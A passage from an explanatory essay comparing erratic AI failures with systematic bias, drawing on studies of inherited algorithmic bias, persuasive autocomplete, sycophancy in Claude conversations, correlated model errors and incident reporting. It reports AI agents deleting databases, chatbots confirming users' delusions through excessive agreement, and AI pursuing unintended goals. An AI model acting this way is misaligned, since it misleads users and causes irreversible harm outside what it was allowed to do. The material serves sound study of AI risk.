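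Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had affected them most, and that the biased and noisy ones had affected them about equally. But by the researchers' measures, the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy.

The effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. People's bias rose by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. The effect grew with exposure. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their bias averaged 5 points and increased by about a point per block.

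These figures are hard to apply to real products because the researchers hard-coded the algorithms' answers, and a 25-point error is far larger than most of the biases auditors have found in hiring models. The task also involved only answers about dots, so random errors couldn't do any damage. In a real product, a wildly wrong command can delete a database. The experiment shows that people pick up a bias from consistent errors but not from random ones, but it can't show that random errors are less harmful overall.

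Glickman and Sharot also tested a real AI system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they requested photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after glimpsing some of these pictures. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time after. The share did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

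### How noise in training data becomes bias

Random errors can also create consistent ones. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups, a bias of 15 points.

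To find out why, they trained the network again on labels with the same tilt but different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Tilt in the labels, points | Tilt in the trained network, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Human judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Random labels contain no information about the faces. If 53% of the labels are "more sad", a network that always gives that answer matches 53% of them, while one that guesses evenly matches only 50%. The best strategy is therefore to answer "more sad" every time, which is what the network did. When nearly all the labels are correct, the faces predict them much better than the tilt toward "more sad" does. Human judgements lie between these extremes.

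Variance in people's judgements became statistical bias in a model trained on them, so a developer can't always treat noise and bias as separate problems. But the size of the increase depends on the model always giving its most likely answer. A model that chose answers in proportion to their probabilities would have said "more sad" about 53% of the time after training on the random labels.

The network's bias then spread to other people. A new group of 50 participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 56.3% when they saw the network's answers after giving their own. By the last block of trials, the figure was 61.4%. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. People switched their answer after 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers passed off the network's answers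 as a person's, participants still became more biased over time, but less so.

### Reviewers who follow a biased tool

Workday's defence, that recruiters make the final decisions, depends on people correcting a biased tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people recruited online in the US. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the test. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

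The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. They based the moderate tilts on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and added extreme tilts to see how far people would follow them. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that reviewers chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
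| Moderate tilt towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme tilt towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate tilt towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme tilt towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Reviewers favoured neither group when they worked without AI or received balanced recommendations. When the recommendations moderately favoured one group, reviewers' choices matched them almost exactly, and even when the bias was extreme, reviewers resisted only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

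Wilson and colleagues found that even reviewers who called the tool's recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. They found no sign that hiring experience changed the tool's influence, though few participants are likely to have had much.

The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow software in general. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so a reviewer lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Recruiters would have more reason to resist if the tool preferred a plainly worse candidate. But the models in Castleman and colleagues' audit favoured some groups mainly when candidates were about equally good, so an employer shouldn't expect human review to remove this kind of bias.

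It is less clear how well such reviewers would catch a blunder. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to overrule it on that point. Even so, participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials as failures of attention. They excluded others because some of the recommendations contained an error, which left 1,526 trials.

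Taking the tool away may not restore people's own judgement, at least not immediately. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. A supposed AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 pictures but was always wrong about one type. People with the AI's advice misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten pictures of that type, against 0.7 for people without it. In a second experiment, participants who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they then judged 25 more pictures alone.

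### Autocomplete that changes opinions

People can see that a hiring recommendation is advice, but they may not think of an autocomplete tool as arguing for anything, because it only offers to finish their sentences. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their text and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

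Several of the same researchers followed this up with two more experiments, both preregistered, on 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two designs.

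In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another could press tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4, with suggestions that leaned left or right on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded these participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

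People who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. That average could mean that everyone moved a little, or that half the participants moved a full point and the rest didn't move. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words.

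The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the AI's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. This fits the definition of opaque influence, although some of those who denied any influence may have been right, since an average effect doesn't show which individuals were influenced.

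Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election, but the experiments don't show that autocomplete could do this. They measured survey answers straight after people wrote an essay, not votes. The researchers had also biased the assistants themselves, so the results show what a biased assistant can do, but not how biased the assistants in ordinary email and word-processing programs are.

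It is also unclear how long the shift lasts. The researchers measured only short-term effects, which could fade within days or build up with repeated use. Glickman and Sharot also left open whether the biases in their experiments persist. Even a temporary shift could matter if it coincides with a decision such as a vote, but a lasting one would do much more harm.

### When warnings work

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

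Other researchers have since found that a different kind of warning does reduce persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six common misconceptions about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to change the person's mind while staying truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by only 0.86 points among people who had first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%.

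This warning may have worked better for two reasons. The chatbot was openly trying to persuade people, which gave them something to argue against, and those who read the strongest warning wrote longer and more argumentative replies. The warning also named an opponent, and both partisan versions reduced persuasion significantly more than a general note that AI models can be biased.

Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning. The warning also made people less willing to accept corrections that most economists would endorse, so they kept some of their mistaken beliefs. A developer that adds similar warnings to its product could reduce the benefit of accurate answers as well as the harm of biased ones.

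### What chat logs show

Experiments with slanted assistants do not show how often ordinary conversations distort what people believe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that it would leave the user in one of three situations:

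- Reality distortion leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe case is one where the AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion replaces the user's own moral judgement with the AI's. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves such judgements to it.
- Action distortion leads the user to act against their own values. In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

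A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three scales. It also rated factors that might increase the risk, such as emotional attachment to the AI or a personal crisis.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe ratings, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

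Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the potential had become real. For reality distortion, they looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, such as by ending a relationship over an imagined conspiracy. For action distortion, the main sign was regret, as when some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The table converts the rates into daily numbers for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative volume.

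| Rating | Share of conversations | Conversations a day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so the 48,000 cases are not a subset of the 76,000 severe ones. Dividing the first number by the second doesn't show that most severe cases ended in harm.

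The true rates could be higher, because many people who act on bad advice never return to the chat to report it, and because the screening step removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe ratings in a test. They could also be lower if some of the ratings were false alarms. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations that passed screening as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. The researchers checked its ratings against a person's on only 50 conversations, too few to rule out such an error rate. The two agreed exactly on 74% of ratings and were within one level on 96%.

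### Why users may not complain

User ratings are little help in finding these cases. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement, and many of those users had expressed regret.

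This suggests that a company that trains its model to earn good ratings will get no clear signal to avoid answers that mislead people. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. The ratings don't prove that people prefer misleading answers, because only some users leave ratings, a rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

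The ratings also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers could not identify the cause. The mix of users who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing things outright. Excessive agreement is consistent, but it pushes people in different directions. If a chatbot strengthens one user's belief that a colleague is spying on them and another's belief that they are a prophet, neither change will show up in the average opinion of all users. Researchers therefore also need to check whether people have moved further in the direction they already leaned.

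The severe ratings would also miss the kind of influence that the autocomplete experiments found. A suggestion that shifts someone's view of the death penalty by half a point looks like ordinary writing help, so no single conversation would stand out. The Claude study is therefore better at counting rare and serious cases than at detecting a slight tilt across all conversations. It also can't detect a slow loss of human control over institutions, which wouldn't show up in individual chats.

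### Why influence is harder to establish than a tilt in decisions

Randomized experiments can show that an AI system changed what people believe or decide, because they assign people to use it at random. Usage logs show what people ask and how often a pattern occurs, but they have no comparison group and seldom record what users believed beforehand. Someone who tells a chatbot about a conspiracy theory may have believed it for years. If the belief is stronger by the end of the conversation, the log can't show whether it would have grown without the chatbot.

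An auditor of a hiring model avoids this problem by submitting the same résumé under two names. There is no equivalent for a person, who can't write the same essay both with and without biased suggestions and come to it fresh each time. Researchers have to compare groups of different people, and the differences between those people hide small effects. With two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

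15.7 × s² / g²

where s is the standard deviation of opinions and g is the shift to detect. This sets the same standard for detection as the formula for paired audits. If s is 1.25 on a five-point scale, a plausible value for a divisive issue, detecting a shift of half a point takes about 100 people per group. A shift of a twentieth of a point takes about 9,800 per group. Asking people for their opinions beforehand lowers these numbers, but each participant still costs far more time and money than another query to a model.

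It is also harder to say when influence is harmful. Glickman and Sharot could call a shift an error because they knew how many dots were moving to the right, but opinions about the death penalty have no such correct answer to be checked against. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a truthful chatbot could change people's opinions a great deal, and many people would call that a benefit. A researcher can measure how far opinions move, but needs a further argument about accuracy, consent or manipulation to call the change harmful.

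To establish opaque influence, the researcher must also show that people failed to notice it. Researchers usually ask them afterwards, but a direct question may alert people to an influence they had missed, and those who did notice it may not want to admit it. The autocomplete researchers hid the purpose of their survey among unrelated questions, which helps measure opinions but can't establish whether each person noticed the influence.

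Randomised trials with real products over several months would answer many of these questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend such trials, along with interviews and studies that follow users across many conversations. A company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of its model and survey the users before, during and after the trial. It would need to keep both versions unchanged throughout.

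## Putting both kinds of harm on one scale

Someone who knows how often a coding agent destroys data and how far a hiring tool tilts still can't say which does more harm. One figure is an accident rate and the other is a gap between groups. To compare them, they need to estimate the expected harm of each in the same unit:

expected harm = exposures × rate × severity

Exposures are the occasions when the harm could happen, such as agent tasks or job applications. The rate is the share of exposures that end in harm, and severity is how bad the harm is on average when it happens. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for AI agents, multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity.

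The approach comes from engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst lists every scenario with its likelihood and consequence, multiplies the two for each scenario, and adds the results to get the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick warned that this single number can mislead, but calculating it is a good way to find out which inputs a ranking depends on.

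### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented, and they cover one month of use.

| | Coding agent that sometimes deletes a database | Hiring tool with a tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 10 million tasks | 500,000 applicants from the less favoured group |
| Rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 percentage point fewer callbacks |
| Number of harms | 100 deletions | 5,000 lost callbacks |
| Severity | $50,000 | $1,000 |
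| Expected harm | $5 million | $5 million |

Because the totals are equal, a change to any one input decides which harm is larger.

| Change to the example | Coding agent | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 deletions costs $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Each lost callback costs $3,000 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Backups cut the cost of each deletion to $5,000 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
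| The employer finds half of the lost applicants in time to interview them | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| The operator fixes the agent after a week, and an audit finds the tilt after a year | $1.2 million | $60 million |

Detection time makes the largest difference here, a factor of about 50. But an operator who knows about one deletion may still be unable to prevent the next.

The number of lost callbacks also depends on what would have happened without the tilt. The example assumes that the less favoured group would have had the other group's callback rate. Suppose instead that the employer has a fixed number of interviews and the two groups are the same size. Removing the tilt would then raise one group's rate by half a point and lower the other's by the same amount. In that case the tilt would have deprived only 2,500 people of a callback, a loss of $2.5 million, and given callbacks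 to 2,500 others. Subtracting the gains from the losses would put the net harm at zero.

Real estimates are seldom precise enough to establish a tie. Suppose the operator saw one deletion in 100,000 test tasks. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, so the monthly harm could be anywhere from $130,000 to $28 million. Suppose also that an auditor measured the hiring tool's one-point gap with 4,560 matched pairs, of which 5.81% were discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo. The 95% range for the gap would be about 0.3 to 1.7 points, or $1.5 million to $8.5 million a month. The agent's range spans a factor of about 200 and the hiring tool's a factor of about six, so more testing of the agent would probably do more to settle the ranking than a larger audit of the hiring tool.

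### Whether errors cancel out

Many AI systems make errors that can go either way, such as salary estimates that are too high or too low. For these, the comparison depends on whether errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a system makes 10,000 estimates. Each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and all of them share a shift of 1.

| | Shared shift | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
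| Typical effect on the total of all 10,000 estimates | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 | 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 |
| Contribution to the squared error of each estimate | 1² = 1 | 10² = 100 |

The shift contributes ten times as much as the noise to the total, but the noise contributes a hundred times as much as the shift to the squared error of each estimate. The number of estimates affects only the total. After 100 estimates, the shift and the noise have each contributed about 100 to it, and beyond that the shift contributes more.

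In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue for looking at individual errors. If two offenders both deserve five years in prison and one gets three years and the other seven, the average is right but both sentences are wrong. Similarly, an insurer loses customers when it charges too much and money when it charges too little.

Squaring the errors is a choice that treats an error of 20 as four times as bad as an error of 10. Noise still dominates if harm is proportional to the size of each error. If the random errors in the example follow a bell curve, the average size of an error is 8.02. Removing the shift would reduce this to 7.98, and removing the noise would reduce it to 1.

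The total is the better measure when people care about the sum and no single error hurts anyone. A finance ministry that uses AI to forecast the tax due from 10,000 firms mainly needs the sum to be right. Election results also depend on totals. If a chatbot moves equal numbers of voters in opposite directions, the result stays the same, but a small push in one direction could change it. Individual errors matter more for drug doses, prison sentences and salary offers, because an overdose for one patient does not make up for an underdose for another.

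Hiring involves both concerns. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, someone concerned with equality between groups would start from GPT-3.5-turbo's net gap of 510 pairs, while someone who objects to arbitrary decisions would start from all 1,396 discordant pairs, whether the name or chance caused the difference.

Neither calculation applies to an agent that deletes databases, because no opposite error offsets a deletion. The harms add up in full, as in the worked example, so the argument that random errors cancel out is no reason to neglect erratic failures of this kind.

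### When many decisions share an error

Random errors add up to only about 1,000 in the example if they are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the total is

n s² (1 + (n − 1) r)

where n is the number of decisions and s is the standard deviation of each error. The individual variances contribute n s², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r s², contribute the rest. With n = 10,000, s = 10 and r = 0.01, the variance is about 101 million. Its square root is about 10,000, so a correlation of one hundredth makes the noise in the total ten times as large and about equal to the shift. The squared error of each estimate stays the same.

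Such a small correlation has this effect because all the decisions share part of their error. The shared part has a standard deviation of s√r, which is 1 in this case, the same size as the shift. It acts like a shift whose size and direction nobody knows in advance. For example, a model update might make a screening tool slightly too strict or slightly too lenient. That change is a matter of chance before the release, but afterwards it affects every employer that uses the new version in the same way, so the harm is systematic.

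When many organisations use the same model, one developer's mistake can become a mistake across a whole market. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which summarises their work, a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker but still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

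Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have led to agreement 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for whether the same company had made them.

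Kim and colleagues then used 20 models to simulate a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same ranking, 75% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, so these rejections may not all have been mistakes.

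Employers that share a model don't necessarily hire fewer people. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person, and those who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because they received several offers and could choose between them. In such a market, the main harm of shared errors is that every employer turns down the same people.

### How alike models' errors are

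The correlation also determines how much an organisation gains by consulting several models. If N models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1) r) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/r, however many models the organisation adds.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on two-choice questions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was no more accurate with 40 copies than with five. Across four different families of small models, the correlation was 0.40, so ten models were equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions focus on common misconceptions, which may have raised both correlations.

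Training may be part of the cause. In another family of models, Begin and colleagues compared versions from before and after training to favour the answers people prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Training meant to improve each model's answers can therefore make copies less useful as checks on one another.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses rough numerical estimates to separate shared error from random error. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. But when the researchers measured each answer against the same model's average for that question and run, the correlation almost disappeared. Averaging removes this remaining noise, as in the *Hot Mess* experiments, but not the error that the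 models share on a question.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question on a Colombian law test wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no way to know which one.

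An average correlation can also greatly understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model using their average correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11%, a thirtieth of the actual rate. The paper compares this with a known problem in pricing bundles of loans, where the average correlation between borrowers understates the chance that many will default together.

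Some measures of shared error are more informative than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because even two perfect forecasters who give a coin toss a 50% chance will be off by the same amount in the same direction every time. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12, although those of eight lower-ranked models correlated at 0.90 on average.

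In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether high agreement shows that models are too alike, since two models may both fail simply because a question is hard. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement in earlier data disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard and the adjustment will hide the shared weakness. When the researchers began with only OpenAI's models and added others, the measured correlation between the OpenAI models rose.

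This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the harm. If every available model gives the same wrong advice about a drug, patients suffer whether the question was hard or the models' training was too similar. Using a wider range of models would help only in the second case.

### What the total leaves out

An expected harm of $5 million a month could come from an average of 100 deletions at $50,000 each. If the deletions are independent, the monthly loss will usually be between $4 million and $6 million. The same figure could come from a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing $5 billion. A large company could pay for the deletions every month, but the rare loss might bankrupt it and leave its customers without compensation.

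Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. They proposed drawing a risk curve, which shows the probability of damage at or above each level. For the 100 deletions, the curve drops almost to zero beyond $6 million, while for the rare disaster it stays at one in 1,000 up to $5 billion. They would draw several curves when the probabilities are uncertain. They also recommended adding a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, with a probability based on the fact that none has happened so far. This category is especially useful for erratic failures, which are hard to foresee.

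This tail risk, the part of a risk that comes from rare, very severe events, is easy to miss in past data. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents do little damage but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 in 1,000 deletions cost $10,000 each and the other costs $40 million, for an average of about $50,000. An operator who looks at the first 100 deletions has a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. An operator who saw none would estimate the average cost at $10,000 and the monthly harm at $1 million instead of $5 million. The problem is greatest when the worst case is human extinction, which no past data could include.

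Systematic errors can also cause rare but extreme harm if many organisations share them. A bank that slightly underestimates the risk of certain loans may lose a little money. But if most banks use the same model and make the same mistake, they may all get into trouble at once, when none of them can easily help the others.

Irreversible harm deserves extra weight because today's estimate may be wrong. An employer that finds its hiring tool is more biased than expected can stop using it and spare future applicants, but a company whose agent has erased the only copy of its records cannot recover them. This does not always favour concentrating on erratic failures, because good backups make many deletions reversible and an applicant who has missed a job may never get another chance at it. The formula does not determine how much extra weight to give irreversible losses, so that remains a matter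 of judgement.

The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Losing $1,000 usually matters more to an unemployed applicant than to a large company's shareholders, and a few large losses may ruin people who could have afforded small ones. Kaplan and Garrick suggest keeping different types of damage, such as lives and property, separate. A decision-maker could list financial losses, injuries and lost opportunities separately for each group affected, and convert them into one figure only if the ranking is still unclear.

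Consent raises a related problem. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only in return for some benefit. That reasoning works best when the same person benefits and bears the risk. A company that gives an agent access to its own database has chosen the risk and gains the agent's work. A job applicant seldom chooses the screening software, and most of the savings go to the employer. Erratic failures can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The executives whose data Replit's agent deleted had presumably not agreed to be part of Lemkin's trial.

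A decision-maker who takes consent seriously could give more weight to harms that people did not accept, though a large enough benefit could then still outweigh the harm to applicants. Alternatively, the decision-maker could set a limit on such harms that no benefit can justify exceeding.

### What incident records miss

When measured rates are unavailable, people often count reported incidents instead, and these counts are growing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added another 148 between May and July 2026. The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories automatically, counted 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the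 safeguards around it*.

Few of the recorded incidents involve slow or widespread social harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type, shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. Unfair discrimination's share of its category has also fallen since 2020, while the share involving exposure to toxic content has risen. We can't conclude that discrimination has become less common, because these are shares of reports.

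*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps that a harm must pass to enter an AI incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If dramatic failures have a 90% chance of passing each step and gradual harms have a 50% chance, 53% of the dramatic failures will enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the gradual harms. The 90% and 50% are invented, but they show how moderate biases at each step multiply into a large one.

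Definitions can add to the problem. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes the AIAAIC repository's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public. A deleted database easily fits this definition, but a one-point gap in callbacks doesn't until someone publishes an audit or files a lawsuit. Even then, the gap may be recorded as a single entry, although it affected thousands of people.

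Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading incident counts can be. They studied US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's support about suicide or self-harm. They counted matching entries in the AI Incident Database and separately estimated how many such conversations took place and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
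| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

According to the estimates, each conversation had become safer, but the total number of harmful responses had grown because far more people used chatbots. Someone who looked only at the database might instead conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimates are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had also measured its models' responses on particularly difficult conversations, so the share of harmful responses may be too high, and a harmful response doesn't always lead to an injury. Even so, these problems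 are far too small to explain the gap between 12 entries and an estimate in the millions.

Company reports to investors omit many of the same harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to filings with the US financial regulator. The matched incidents included 796 system failures, such as false information, security weaknesses and unreliable performance, but only 169 cases of harm to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In their filings, companies named the relevant type of risk for 67% of the system failures and 2% of these social harms. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

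An unreliable system may fail in the same way every time, so the two groups don't correspond to erratic and systematic harms. The 2% also depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of social harms missing from the filings fell from 98% to 58%, which was still higher than the share for system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues think social harms are missing mainly because companies must disclose risks that matter to investors, and harm spread across the public rarely costs a company anything.

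In principle, dividing the number of recorded incidents by the chance that an incident gets recorded gives an estimate of the true number. Suppose a database contains 100 erratic failures and five systematic harms. If it captures one in ten erratic failures and one in 1,000 systematic harms, the true numbers are 1,000 and 5,000, and the ranking reverses. But nobody knows these chances, and small errors in the lower one would greatly change the result.

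Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases from the overlap between two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80 and 40 appear on both, the second list contains 40% of the first. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total is 80 / 0.4 = 200. This method requires the lists to be independent, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on news coverage. They therefore tend to miss the same cases, which makes the estimate too low, especially for harms that journalists seldom notice.

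For widespread harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A paired audit can also be used to estimate the harm from a hiring tool, because an analyst can multiply the measured gap by the number of applicants without waiting for complaints. Incident records can still help set a minimum on the number of harms and explain how a particular failure happened.

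## Deciding which comes first when the worst case is a catastrophe

Multiplying exposures, rate and severity works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If the yearly chance of extinction from AI is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, far more than deleted databases or biased hiring tools cause. If it is one in 100 million, the expected toll is 80. The ranking depends on which probability is used, and no test or incident record can show which is closer to the truth.

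In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such probabilities to set policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. But someone who has to set priorities still needs a view of how a catastrophe would come about. There are four common views:

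- Accidents first: the worst outcomes will come from unpredictable errors in systems that people can't stop in time.
- Wrong goals first: they will come from AI that consistently pursues an aim its makers did not intend.
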